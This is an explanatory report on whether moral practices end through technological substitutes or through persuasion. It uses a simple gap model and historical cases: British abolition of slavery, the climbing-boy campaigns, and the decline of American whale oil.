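# How moral practices end: technological substitutes, persuasion and the effect of advanced AI

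## Two ways a practice can end

In this report, a practice is any common way of doing something that people can judge right or wrong, such as whaling, keeping slaves or eating meat. Practices can decline or end through persuasion or substitution. Persuasion is change in moral views through argument, testimony, campaigning or conversation, together with the conduct and laws that follow from it. The usual example is the abolition of slavery, where campaigners changed what people believed and then what the law allowed. Substitution is the decline of a practice because people switch, for reasons other than morality, to a substitute, meaning a product, machine or process that does the same job better or more cheaply. This often happens before most people object to the old way. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant to both, since engineers can use it to develop substitutes and people now discuss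 moral questions with it.

### The claim about whales and horses

The boldest case for substitution comes from people who want to replace meat. Paul Shapiro, a former vice president of the Humane Society of the United States who now runs a company that makes meat analogues, holds that kerosene did more for whales, and engines more for horses, than any campaigner did. In *Can Technology Liberate Animals?*, a 2020 interview with Splice Today, he said that "there's really no category of animal exploitation that was ended by humane sentiment." In *Writings*, he adds that metal pens ended the plucking of live geese for quills, Bakelite replaced ivory in billiard balls, and synthetic biology now supplies the insulin that once came from pigs and cattle.

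Bruce Friedrich, who founded the Good Food Institute to promote alternatives to conventional meat, makes the same argument in the 2026 book *Meat*. As Protein Production Technology summarises it, cars replaced horses and smartphones replaced landlines without a mass campaign, because they were better tools. Both men use history to support a forecast about plant-based products and cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without the need to raise and slaughter an animal. If the rule holds, work on cheaper substitutes will do more for farm animals than appeals to conscience.

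Shapiro has a commercial stake in that conclusion, but a more serious problem is that the list contains only practices that ended. It therefore cannot show how often a practice continued despite a good substitute, or how often an invention made things worse. Shapiro concedes that some inventions do make things worse and names factory farming as an example. A sympathetic essay, *Cultivated meat and ‘technological solutionism’*, accepts the history but grants that animal farming is more entrenched than whale oil or horse-drawn carriages ever were. It argues that activists will still have to win public research money, defend the cultivated meat industry against the conventional one and perhaps, much later, get meat from slaughtered animals taxed or banned. The essay also invites critics to produce a competing history.

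The claim is also limited to common uses of animals that have essentially ended, so a local ban on a luxury does not refute it. It does not cover slavery or child labour.

### Conduct, opinion and law

People can stop a practice, come to oppose it or outlaw it, and each can happen without the others. People could switch from horses to cars without any view about how horses were treated. Opinion can also turn against a practice while conduct gets worse. Many people credit the philosopher Peter Singer's 1975 book *Animal Liberation* with starting the modern animal-rights movement. Yet Singer judged in *Half a Century of Animal Liberation Is Not Enough* that humans now inflict more suffering on animals than they did in 1975, because animal production has grown and intensified. Law can also fail to restrain conduct. Governments set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to limit whaling,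 but the world catch then rose steeply.

Shapiro's rule is about what people do, but some of its supporters also make a claim about their opinions. Plant Yourself's *Meat Without Animals*, a podcast episode with Shapiro, introduces his view by saying that people became open to the arguments for treating horses kindly once cars had made horses unnecessary. That may be true, but a fall in the number of working horses doesn't show it. The claim needs evidence of what people thought before and after cars replaced horses.

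### A model of giving up a practice

A simple model, which does not describe any real population, helps separate the two routes. The gap is how much better off a person is with the practice than with the best substitute, leaving moral concerns aside. The strength of the person's moral objection is how much they would give up to avoid taking part in something they think wrong. They stop the practice when the objection is larger than the gap, which can happen because persuasion strengthens the objection or because substitution shrinks the gap.

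Suppose that moral costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 across a population and that the gap is 8 for everyone. Only the 20% of people whose moral cost is above 8 abstain. If an inventor improves the substitute until the gap is 3, everyone with a moral cost above 3 abstains, which is 70% of people. If the substitute stays the same but a campaign adds 5 to everyone's moral cost, costs run from 5 to 15 and the gap is still 8, so 70% abstain in this case too.

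In general, if the gap is *g* and a campaign has added *c* to everyone's moral cost, the share who abstain is

(10 + *c* − *g*) / 10

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. Only the difference between *g* and *c* affects conduct. Somebody who counts abstainers and nothing else therefore cannot tell an invention from a campaign, or from a mixture of the two (a gap of 5.5 and a campaign worth 2.5 also give 70%).

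The two populations would respond differently to a new practice that raised the same moral objection and had a gap of 8. Where an invention ended the old practice, the strength of people's moral objections still ranges from 0 to 10, so 20% would refuse the new one. Where a campaign ended it, 70% would refuse. This assumes that the campaign taught people something general. If it only made them pity whales, they would be no more likely than before to refuse a new way of using pigs.

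The model also shows why substitution can be so thorough. A substitute that is better outright pushes the gap below zero, so even people with no moral concern switch, whereas the campaign worth 5 leaves 30% of the population where they were. Substitution may also last longer. Witwicki and Greig (2018), in *Animal Advocacy Strategies*, a conference talk on whether animal advocates should back food technology or social change, observed that people keep a technology once they know how to make it, whereas social change can reverse. In the model, abstention falls back to 20% if the campaign's effect wears off, but stays at 70% if the better substitute remains on sale.

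A legal fine of 5 for engaging in the practice cuts the gap from 8 to 3. People who obey only to avoid the fine have not changed their minds about the practice, but their conduct still counts as a result of persuasion if a campaign got the law passed.

The model's largest simplification is that the gap and the moral cost move independently. Witwicki pointed to studies suggesting that people who eat animals, or are thinking about eating them, rate them as less morally valuable than they otherwise would. If so, people who switch because of price may come to care more about animals afterwards. Friedrich has drawn a parallel with slavery. 80,000 Hours, introducing a podcast interview with him, explained that Northerners before the American Civil War found slavery easier to oppose because they profited less from it. The parallel is suggestive, though the North and South differed in many other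 ways. If everyone in the model who switches to the improved substitute gains 2 in moral cost, 40% refuse the new practice when it arrives, instead of 20%. Much of the disagreement over substitution depends on whether real people change in this way, which is an empirical question.

Moral concern can also lead to substitutes, because people who care about animals want them more and may fund or invent them. Witwicki's examples were clean energy and electric cars, which she attributed more to moral concern about the climate than to a pure interest in efficiency.

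### Four dates, and what they cannot prove

Because conduct alone cannot tell the routes apart, each historical case needs four dates:

- when the substitute became competitive with the practice on price and quality
- when the practice shrank
- when opinion turned against it
- when the law changed

A case fits substitution if a competitive substitute appeared first, the practice then declined, and opinion and law turned against it later or never. A case fits persuasion if opinion turned against the practice and the law changed while it was still profitable and had no good substitute.

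These dates are all hard to determine. A substitute may be competitive for one use and useless for another, and lard oil and coal gas competed with whale oil before anyone drilled for petroleum. The only evidence of opinion before polling is indirect, such as petitions and society memberships. A law may go unenforced for decades.

Even firm dates do not establish why a practice declined, because something other than the substitute may have shrunk it. *Whale blubber and horse manure* attributes the decline of American whaling largely to the scarcity of whales, and then to the Civil War, which kept Union whalers in port while kerosene gained a market. Scarcity also narrows the cost gap between a practice and its substitute by making the practice more expensive, but that change is not due to invention.

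Messinger and Trembath argue in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice* that the political will to regulate depends on a reasonable expectation of suitable substitutes. If they are right, a ban can depend on a substitute that is not yet in general use. Their argument is plausible but hard to refute, because someone is nearly always working on an alternative.

Moral concern may also have helped the substitute succeed. American humane societies closely followed and applauded the experiments with horseless transport, according to a biography quoted in Splice Today's *The Forgotten Impact of Horse Flu*. People can also refuse a competitive substitute. Witwicki gave the example of nuclear power, which by her figures reached 80% of the electricity grid in France and 20% in the United States, and she attributed the difference to advocacy and attitudes. Comparisons between places, or between uses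 of the same product, are therefore better evidence than a single sequence of events. If a practice ended earlier wherever the substitute arrived earlier, and opinion was much the same everywhere, substitution is the better explanation.

### Rebound and displacement

A practice may also decline only temporarily. It rebounds when it grows after a substitute appears, because technology has also made the practice cheaper or created new uses for it. Whaling is the standard example. *Why Oil Didn't Save the Whales* (Resilience, 2020) reports that in 1950, a century after kerosene lamp oil came on the market, whalers took more than three times as many sperm whales as in 1850. A count that ended when the first market collapsed would miss this growth. Messinger and Trembath, who defend kerosene's role in the nineteenth-century decline, accept that oil-powered ships and new demand for whale products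 drove the later, higher peak.

Displacement is the amount of the old practice that disappears for each unit of the substitute sold. If shops sell 100 kilograms of plant-based mince and meat sales are 25 kilograms lower than they would otherwise have been, displacement is 0.25. The remaining 75 kilograms replaced other foods or added to what people ate. Displacement can be low even without any rebound, because buyers can add the new product and keep buying the old one.

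The best-known measurements come from energy. *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (2012) examined most of the world's nations over about fifty years. On average, each unit of energy from other sources displaced less than a quarter of a unit of fossil-fuel energy, and less than a tenth in electricity generation. *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?* used data for 146 nations from 1960 to 2021 and again found only partial displacement worldwide. The rate was higher on average in the middle tier of the world economy than in the richest nations, so there is no fixed rate to apply to meat or animal testing. These averages also cover decades in which the world's demand for energy grew, and they are weak evidence about a substitute that beats the old product in every use. But they do show that we can't assume each sale of a substitute removes one unit of the old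 practice.

### How technology changes morals

Shrinking the gap is one of several ways technology can affect what people think and do. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, sort these ways into six mechanisms under three headings: how people decide, how they relate to one another and how they perceive situations. They use "moral change" to mean change in people's moral beliefs and habits, and leave open whether moral truth itself changes. The last column below applies their scheme to substitution.

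| Heading | What technology changes | Example | Part in substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The options open to people | Mechanical ventilation preserves organs for donation after brain death | Direct: the substitute is a new option |
| Decisions | The costs of a choice | Contraception lowers the risk of unwanted pregnancy | Direct: a smaller gap makes abstaining cheaper |
| Relationships | Whom or what people can relate to | Online contact with distant strangers; robots as companions | Not needed |
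| Relationships | Burdens and expectations | Constant email creates an expectation of prompt replies | Possible later, if people come to expect others to use the substitute |
| Relationships | The balance of power | Cameras help states to watch citizens and citizens to expose police brutality | Possible later, as the old industry loses money and influence |
| Perception | Information, mental models and metaphors | Ultrasound images change how parents see a foetus | Not needed, though persuasion often relies on it |

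Substitution needs only the two mechanisms that concern decisions. The cost mechanism can work in either direction, though. Contraception made it easier to do something many people condemned, and the condemnation faded, whereas a substitute makes it easier to avoid the practice.

The option mechanism can also affect opinion. Danaher and Sætra point out that new options take away old excuses. Someone with only a landline could be out of reach without explanation, while someone with a mobile phone may have to justify not answering. By the same reasoning, a person who says there is no alternative to meat loses that defence when a good alternative goes on sale, and others can criticise the choice to carry on. A smaller gap could raise moral costs in this way. Expectations can also feed a rebound. Some researchers whom Danaher and Sætra cite argue that washing machines led households to expect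 cleaner clothes and so to do more washing, while others find that domestic appliances freed a good deal of women's time.

Danaher and Sætra do not rank the mechanisms or claim that the list is complete, and other philosophers have added to it. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to them, argues that moral concepts such as "brain death" and "reproductive autonomy" shape the effects of a technology, which suggests that the same invention could lead to different moral conclusions in societies with different concepts. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, drew five patterns from case studies. In one case, as Downes summarises it, better pistols led to a decline in duelling. On the gap model, the pistols narrowed the gap by making duelling worse for those who took part, not by providing a substitute for it.

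Technology also helps persuade people. Greig mentioned televised images of the Vietnam War, which increased opposition to it. Shapiro became an animal advocate after watching a friend's videotape of factory farms, circuses and fur farms at 13.

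## Slavery and climbing boys, 1787 to 1888: change led by campaigns

By the middle of the eighteenth century most people in Britain already thought slavery immoral, according to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). But few of them acted on that view, and no sizeable group campaigned against slavery or the slave trade before the early 1780s. British ships went on carrying captives across the Atlantic. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown discusses people of the time who learned about the trade, recoiled from it and took no action. The campaigners who organised in 1787 therefore had to get Britons to care enough about slavery to make sacrifices to end it.

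### How the campaign worked

Most of the organisers were Quakers, a small pacifist Protestant sect that had by then forbidden its members to deal in slaves. Quakers had money, printers and a national network of meetings, but the law kept them out of Parliament. In May 1787 nine of them joined three Anglicans in London to form a committee against the slave trade. The committee did not yet campaign against slavery itself, because Parliament could clearly regulate British shipping, whereas freeing the slaves would mean attacking property. It also hoped that planters who could no longer buy new captives would treat the people they already held better, though Kaufmann and Pape note that this did not happen.

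Thomas Clarkson, one of the Anglicans, interviewed sailors and surgeons in Bristol and Liverpool and learned that the voyages killed crewmen as well as captives, which damaged the argument that the trade trained seamen for the navy. The committee printed a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* showing captives lying in packed rows. In 1789 Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published an account of his life and travelled the country selling it.

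Petitions turned sympathy into political pressure. In 1792 the House of Commons received more than 500, with roughly 390,000 signatures. A smaller petition from 1789 is better evidence of motive. Kaufmann and Pape report that 769 Sheffield cutlers used it to tell Parliament that they expected to lose exports to Africa but still wanted the slave trade abolished.

After the Commons voted down an abolition bill in 1791, pamphleteers urged families to give up West Indian sugar. Clarkson thought about 300,000 people did so. Women, who had no vote, could take part in the boycott as fully as men. Moral concern also created a market for a substitute, and some grocers began to advertise sugar from the East Indies. But the boycott did not shrink the industry. World sugar production reached a record in 1805, and British colonies grew more than half of it.

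William Wilberforce, an evangelical MP, led the parliamentary campaign through years of failed motions. In 1806 Parliament banned the supply of slaves to recently captured colonies, and in 1807 it abolished the British slave trade. That year Wilberforce wrote that slavery itself should continue for a while, according to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*.

Campaigners turned to slavery itself in the 1820s, and they won partly because the balance of votes in Parliament happened to favour them. Their core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. The three largest Dissenting sects made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the ruling aristocracy agreed to abolish the slave trade in 1807 partly to repair its own reputation. In 1832 Dissenters supplied the decisive margin for a Whig election victory and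 could demand emancipation in return.

The act of 1833 freed the youngest children at once and bound most other slaves to work for their former owners as "apprentices", until Parliament ended that arrangement early, in 1838. Parliament paid the owners £20 million and the slaves nothing. The government already owed about £800 million, and officials expected the payment to require a 4% rise in all taxes for ten years.

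Kaufmann and Pape do not think sympathy for distant strangers explains most of this. Many Dissenters feared God would punish England for slavery, and they saw slavery as part of a corrupt system that also included the aristocracy and the established Church. If so, people learned less from the campaign about the equal worth of all human beings than its slogans suggest, and its supporters might not have opposed the next cruelty they came across.

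Other countries followed Britain's example more slowly than the campaigners had hoped. Slave traders evaded British patrols by changing flags, and between 1811 and 1850 they shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic. Britain used bribes, naval force and treaties to stop them. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, emphasizes the treaties, which international and national courts enforced. Under British coercion, Brazil enforced its ban on slave imports from 1850 and Cuba from 1867. Slavery itself ended in the United States in 1865, in Cuba in 1886 and in Brazil in 1888.

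### Was slavery already failing?

The main rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery once it no longer served the country's economic interests. In his view, profits from slaves and sugar had helped to finance British industry. Then a century of growing cane exhausted the soil of Britain's Caribbean islands, American independence disrupted their trade, and rival colonies produced sugar more cheaply. Industrialists who wanted free trade came to see the planters and their protected market as a burden. He thought the humanitarians won because powerful economic interests no longer opposed them.

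Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, argued that the slave colonies were close to the height of their potential before 1807, not in decline as Williams's account implies, and that public mobilisation forced Britain to damage its own economy. According to The New York Review of Books, his central evidence was that the British West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline only well after abolition. Kaufmann and Pape put the peak at 21%, in 1803–07. British ships carried 52% of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were still rising.

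The decline came later, in the 35 years after 1807, when British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar production was 15%. Planters were much weaker in 1833 than in 1807, as Williams's argument requires, but the 1807 ban on importing slaves had done much to weaken them.

A sympathetic essay on the history site Bunk takes up Williams's point that the loss of the American colonies reduced the number of slaves in the empire and so made abolition easier. That is hard to dispute, but it does not show that slavery had become unprofitable. Selwyn Carrington and David Beck Ryden, historians closer to Williams than to Drescher, have argued that planters could be in financial trouble even while output grew, and Ryden stresses a glut that pushed down sugar prices shortly before 1807.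 A slump may help explain the timing of the vote, but not why Britain then spent sixty years suppressing other countries' slave trades.

Williams also had a point that Britain kept buying goods produced by slaves. In 1846 Parliament equalised the sugar duties, which let slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil compete on the same terms as sugar from the emancipated colonies. Lancashire's mills largely used cotton picked by American slaves. Moral objections had led Britain to free its own slaves at great expense, but most British consumers still bought what other countries' slaves produced.

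Most historians now reject the claim that economic decline caused abolition, and Kaufmann and Pape call it discredited. Williams's separate claim, that slavery helped to pay for the Industrial Revolution, doesn't depend on the first.

### What abolition cost Britain

The fullest estimate comes from Kaufmann and Pape, who added up Britain's losses between 1808 and 1867, expressing each as an average yearly share of national income.

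| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Sugar-carrying trade | 0.23% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to planters | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs of suppression | 0.05% |

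The stated total is 1.78%, but the entries add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with supplies to slave traders. Either total is far above the 0.23% of national income that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

The size of the estimate depends much more on its method than on this discrepancy. Compensation and suppression together come to only 0.14%. Most of the remainder is business that Britain would have done if it had stayed in the slave trade and its colonies had kept importing slaves, which nobody can observe. Compensation is also a doubtful entry in a national total, because many slave owners lived in Britain and paying them only moved money between Britons.

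Kaufmann and Pape calculate that protecting free-grown sugar cost British consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. The total over those eleven years was between £55 million and £60 million, nearly three times the compensation paid to slave owners.

Drescher put the overall loss higher, at 5% of GDP, according to *Longtermism and Animal Farming Trajectories* (Dello-Iacovo, 2022). The paper attributes this loss to the end of British slavery and the drop in sugar production that followed, but does not give the calculation. Lost sugar alone could hardly account for so much, because the entire British West Indian crop was worth about 4% of national income in 1805–06.

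Britain also lost about 5,000 lives, mostly sailors who died of disease off West Africa. Opponents of the naval patrols publicised their cost and tried to end them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan, which found that ideology was the dominant factor in parliamentary votes for the patrols. This is stronger evidence of moral motives than any total of national losses, because a country can lose a lot by mistake, whereas these politicians knew the cost when they voted.

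### Would slavery have ended anyway?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses abolition to argue that moral progress can depend on chance. In Dello-Iacovo's summary, slavery might have ended decades or centuries later, or never, if Quakers had not been so pivotal in the early movement. If economic forces were not ending slavery, its abolition depended on a movement that grew from a small sect.

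Much evidence supports this. Dissenters were never close to a majority, and Kaufmann and Pape think they almost certainly needed favourable party politics to succeed. Wealth and Protestantism were evidently not enough, since the Netherlands, which was also rich, commercial and largely Protestant, produced no comparable mass movement and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

Historians who think abolition was likely anyway can point to causes that did not depend on a few Quakers. Although Kaufmann and Pape emphasise luck, they trace the rise of the Dissenting sects to broad changes in British society, including the growth of an urban middle class that felt alienated from the established Church. Others emphasise the slaves' own resistance. In 1791 slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolution that destroyed slavery there. According to the essay in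 *Bunk*, this revolution led to abolition, an argument C. L. R. James developed in *The Black Jacobins*.

Slavery ended in Haiti without a British campaign, but that does not show it would have ended everywhere. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon reversed the decision in 1802, and France abolished it for good only in 1848. Without the Quakers, abolition might plausibly have come some decades later. It is much harder to assess whether slavery would have lasted forever, because that requires guessing about every later movement and revolt that might have taken the Quakers' place.

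### The cotton gin

The cotton gin strengthened slavery in the United States, although machines that could do the work of slaves might have ended it. It was the most important early machine of this kind. Short-fibre cotton, which grew well inland, has seeds that cling to the fibre, and one person cleaning it by hand could produce only about a pound a day. In 1793 Eli Whitney built a gin with a rotating cylinder whose wire teeth pulled the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds. With it, a worker could clean about fifty pounds a day.

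People still had to plant and pick cotton by hand, so field labour became more valuable when the gin made cleaning cheaper. Planters moved inland and took slaves with them. The number of slaves in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. This growth had other causes too, since demand from British mills was growing and the United States was taking more land from Native Americans. But the gin shows how a machine that replaces one task can enlarge a practice by raising the value of the other tasks. In the terms of the gap model, the gin made slavery more profitable relative to the alternatives.

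Mechanical cotton pickers came too late to explain American emancipation. Dello-Iacovo reports MacAskill's point that Southern agriculture did not mechanise until the twentieth century. Mechanical pickers spread widely only after the Second World War, about eighty years after the Civil War ended American slavery. Free workers could replace slaves without machines, but the British experience with sugar suggests that they were not always cheaper.

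### The climbing boys and the brush

Slavery ended in the British colonies without a cheaper substitute, while a workable substitute for climbing boys was available for about seventy years before chimney sweeps stopped using them. Master sweeps sent boys, some as young as four, up narrow flues to clear soot. Boys burned or suffocated in the chimneys, and soot caused scrotal cancer in many who survived to adulthood.

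Reformers wanted a machine to sweep chimneys partly because it would strengthen the case for a ban. A society for replacing climbing boys formed in February 1803, and its treasurer describes its origins in Mayhew's *London Labour and the London Poor, volume 2*. Wilberforce was among its leaders, so at least some of the concern that had driven the campaign against the slave trade carried over. The RSA's *Premiums for chimney brushes* describes how George Smart soon won a prize for his "scandiscope", a brush that a sweep pushed up the chimney from the fireplace. It was cheap, weighed no more than a musket and worked in all but the most crooked flues.

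Master sweeps had reason to resist the brush, because it meant doing hard work themselves instead of leaving it to a boy, and it let bricklayers and servants compete with them. The society subsidised the machines and offered prizes for using them, but according to the RSA, many sweeps deliberately misused them to turn customers against them. Van Manen (2010), in *The Climbing Boy Campaigns in Britain, c. 1770-1840*, found that only 39 people were using machines with the society's approval in 1821. The society eventually stopped supplying most sweeps and looked for other operators.

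Householders did not always welcome the newcomers. Some pitied local sweeps who might lose their living, including sweeps who treated their boys kindly. Van Manen traced what happened in 25 places where campaigners introduced machines in 1828 and 1829. In nine, established sweeps co-operated. In seven, they misused the machines and campaigners gave the work to outsiders. In four, pressure from sweeps and householders forced campaigners to take machines back from outsiders. Outsiders built a successful business in only five.

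There were also doubts about the brush. Campaigners and sweeps held public trials in which a machine cleaned one flue before a boy did, then reversed the order for the next. The winner was whichever brought down more soot on the second sweep. Both sides quoted an 1819 report by the Surveyor General of the Board of Works, who found after official trials that machines could safely sweep 990 out of every 1,000 flues but thought a total ban on climbing boys impracticable because of the danger of fire.

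Van Manen found that many MPs and peers wanted to protect the boys but were unsure about the brush or about interfering with trade. Older histories had described the parliamentary struggle as one between humane reformers and callous reactionaries. The House of Lords rejected a bill for tighter regulation in 1804 and one to phase out climbing in 1819. In the 1819 debate Lord Lauderdale compared the reformers to an Irishman who wanted his neighbours to sweep their chimneys with ducks to spare the geese. The joke got a laugh and helped to defeat the bill.

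### Laws that nobody had to enforce

Parliament passed laws, but for decades they changed little outside a few cities. An act of 1788 set a minimum age of eight for apprentices, but UK Parliament says officials never enforced it. When MPs asked ten London police offices for their records of sweeps' apprentices in 1825, only two could supply anything close to what the act required. The preamble to the *Chimney Sweepers Act 1834* states that the earlier rules had not protected the children. The new act raised the minimum age to ten and required builders to make flues more suitable for machines, but still allowed boys to climb.

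The real ban was the UK Parliament's *Chimney Sweepers and Chimneys Regulation Act 1840*, which from 1842 punished anyone who forced or allowed a person under 21 to climb a chimney. Twelve years later, the reformer Lord Shaftesbury told the House of Lords that 4,000 children were still climbing chimneys, according to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates.

Shaftesbury explained why in an 1864 speech, also in Hansard. He mostly blamed householders, especially rich ones, who refused to let a machine into the house or pay for the small doors that some flues needed. Sweeps who would not use boys lost customers, including magistrates and women who said they pitied the children. Builders ignored the rules on new flues. Campaigners brought hundreds of cases a year, but magistrates demanded evidence that was almost impossible to get and convicted in only a small proportion of cases.

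By then, machines could adequately replace climbing boys. In London, where sweeps had used machines almost exclusively for 21 years, flues caused 8.6% of fires in 1843–62, down from 11.8% in the previous ten years. Edinburgh had used by-laws to suppress climbing for thirty years, and Glasgow, Bath and Leicester had also stopped it. But Shaftesbury said the use of climbing boys was growing across most of the provinces. The same machine was available everywhere, so its availability alone cannot explain why some cities gave up climbing boys and others did not. Edinburgh provides the clearest evidence that enforcement made the difference. The evidence from London is less clear because the campaign had been strongest there and may have changed habits as well as the law.

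Shaftesbury was arguing for a bill that became the act of 1864, which banned sweeps from bringing anyone under 16 into a house where they were cleaning a chimney. Sweeps could no longer use the excuse that a boy was only there to help. The Spectator reported a penalty of £10, which was a large sum for a sweep but would deter only those who expected to pay it. If one offence in a hundred led to a conviction, for example, the average fine per offence would be only two shillings.

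In February 1875 Shaftesbury told the Lords about George Brewster, a boy of 14 or 15 who had suffocated after his master sent him up a flue in Cambridge. According to London Museum's *Chimney sweeps’ soot-stained past*, Brewster was the last climbing boy to die from his work. Hansard records that Shaftesbury thought the existing law strong enough but complained that magistrates often would not convict. UK Parliament's *Chimney Sweepers Act 1875*, passed that August, gave each chief officer of police the duty of enforcing the bans of 1840 and 1864. Sweeps who employed anyone now needed a certificate from the police each year, and a court could take it away if they broke the earlier acts. The fines for working without one were small, at ten shillings for a first offence and up to twenty after that, but a sweep who kept using boys could now lose the right to run his business.

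## Whale oil, 1846 to 1986: kerosene, industrial whaling and the moratorium

American whaling collapsed in much the same period that Shaftesbury spent decades fighting sweeps, householders and magistrates over climbing boys, but there was no comparable campaign against whaling. Shapiro and others who believe that substitutes end such practices therefore treat whale oil as one of their clearest examples. They are partly right, but the American industry began to shrink before kerosene was on sale, and in the twentieth century whalers in engine-powered ships killed far more whales than the sailing fleets had.

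### The American fleet at its peak

The American whaling fleet had more than 700 vessels in 1846, according to Resilience. Its crews hunted sperm whales for sperm oil, which burned brightly in street lamps and lighthouses and lubricated the spindles in cotton mills. The wax in it made the best candles. Crews also hunted right whales, bowheads and other baleen whales, which have flexible plates in their mouths instead of teeth. Traders called the oil from these species "whale oil". It smelled worse than sperm oil and cost less than half as much, so people burned it in household lamps and greased locomotives with it. The plates, sold as whalebone, stiffened corsets.

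*Product Markets* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997) lists yearly figures for the fleet's output and the price of oil in New Bedford, the Massachusetts port that sent out about half of all American whaling voyages. The numbers below are five-year averages of those figures, with output in millions of gallons a year and prices in 1880 dollars per gallon.

| Years | Sperm oil output | Sperm oil price | Whale oil output | Whale oil price |
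|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840–44 | 4.97 | $1.00 | 6.58 | $0.40 |
| 1845–49 | 3.67 | $1.16 | 8.33 | $0.42 |
| 1850–54 | 2.84 | $1.41 | 7.52 | $0.61 |
| 1855–59 | 2.55 | $1.41 | 6.21 | $0.63 |
| 1860–64 | 2.07 | $1.30 | 3.21 | $0.60 |
| 1865–69 | 1.31 | $1.29 | 2.46 | $0.62 |
| 1870–74 | 1.36 | $1.10 | 1.62 | $0.48 |
| 1900–04 | 0.57 | $0.67 | 0.12 | $0.44 |

Between the late 1840s and the late 1850s, the price of whale oil rose by about half and the price of sperm oil by about a fifth, while output of both fell. Demand for light and lubrication was growing with the American economy, and whalers could not meet it at the old price. If they had simply been losing customers to better lamps, prices should have fallen along with output, as they did later.

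### Rivals before petroleum

The high price of whale oil gave inventors a reason to look for alternatives. In January 1851, a New Bedford trade paper complained that high prices had brought many substitutes into the market and damaged sales.

One alternative to whale oil was camphene, which distillers made from turpentine and sometimes mixed with alcohol. It burned brightly without any smell, but it could explode. Turpentine cost more than whale oil before 1850 and less during the 1850s. By 1860, camphene accounted for almost a tenth of the value of the main lighting and lubricating products.

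In the late 1830s, Cincinnati soap makers discovered that heating lard with alkali produced a lard oil that flowed more easily in lamps. The process also left a hard fat for making candles, which cost a third less than sperm candles in the 1850s. American lighthouses switched from sperm oil to lard oil in 1862.

Coal gas did the most damage to whale oil sales in the cities. It spread slowly at first in the United States, where the first gas company, in Baltimore, laid only two miles of pipe in twenty years. In 1846 Congress cut the duty from $1.75 to $0.40 a ton on the British coal best suited to making gas. The New York Gas Company switched to this coal in 1849 and lowered its gas price from 70 cents per hundred cubic feet to 60, and eventually to 40. The number of American cities with some gas lighting rose from seven in 1840 to 41 by 1860. New Bedford opened its own gasworks in 1853, under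 a president from a well-known whaling family.

Producers began making kerosene from coal in the 1850s. They wanted a lubricant, but it sold better as lamp fuel because it was cheaper than whale oil and much safer than camphene. By the 1860 census, the output of coal oil and kerosene producers was worth more than that of whale and sperm oil refiners.

Between 1850 and 1860 the share of refined whale and fish oils in American spending on lamp fuels and lubricants fell from 67% to 21%. The market had grown about two and a half times, so whalers' sales fell less sharply than their share. Exports also rose, from 8% of American sperm oil in the early 1840s to 59% in the early 1860s, mostly because Britain's own whaling industry had declined.

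Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania in August 1859. The historian Walter Tower, writing in 1907, thought this first oil well doomed American whaling, but Davis and colleagues think competitors had already doomed it. Petroleum made the collapse faster and more complete. In its second year, the petroleum industry produced more oil than the whale fishery had in its best year. Whale oil cost about twice as much as refined petroleum in the 1860s, four times as much in the 1870s and seven times as much in the 1880s.

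Even then whaling did not end at once, because a whale yields several products and petroleum did not replace them all at the same time. Petroleum alone was a poor lubricant, and the best early mixtures contained sperm or whale oil. By the mid-1880s refiners had learned to do without either. Corset makers still bought whalebone, and its price rose as fashion increased demand and the shrinking fleet supplied less. When a substitute replaces one whale product, whalers can carry on as long as enough buyers want another.

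### Scarce whales, scarce sailors and the Civil War

*Whale blubber and horse manure* attributes the decline mainly to a scarcity of whales. *Spatial and Seasonal Distribution of American Whaling and Whales* reports that whalers greatly reduced the number of right whales in the North Pacific and around New Zealand within a decade. *Dynamic patterns of overexploitation in fisheries* finds that a standard predator-prey model, with whaling ships as predators and whales as prey, fits American oil output and fleet tonnage well. The fit is weak evidence of scarcity, however, because output and tonnage would also have risen and then fallen if demand for whale oil had.

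Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997) report a more direct test in *In Retrospect*, the last chapter of the same book. They estimated how the productivity of New Bedford voyages varied with hunting pressure and found no large harmful effect. They judge that no serious shortage of whales caused the industry to contract. They accept that Americans hunted the Pacific gray whale almost to extinction, but these were never an important part of the catch. Bowheads became substantially scarcer only long after the industry had begun to decline.

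Sperm whales were in even less danger. Whitehead and Shin (2022), in *Current global population size, post-whaling trend and historical trajectory of sperm whales*, estimate that there were about 1.95 million before commercial hunting began in 1712. Sailing crews killed about 300,000 over the next two centuries, according to Scientific American's *World's Whaling Slaughter Tallied at 3 Million*. Ignoring births, that is about 15% of the original population, or 23% if the population was at the low end of the estimated range. Whales could still be hard to find in a particular hunting ground, but the oceans had not run out of them.

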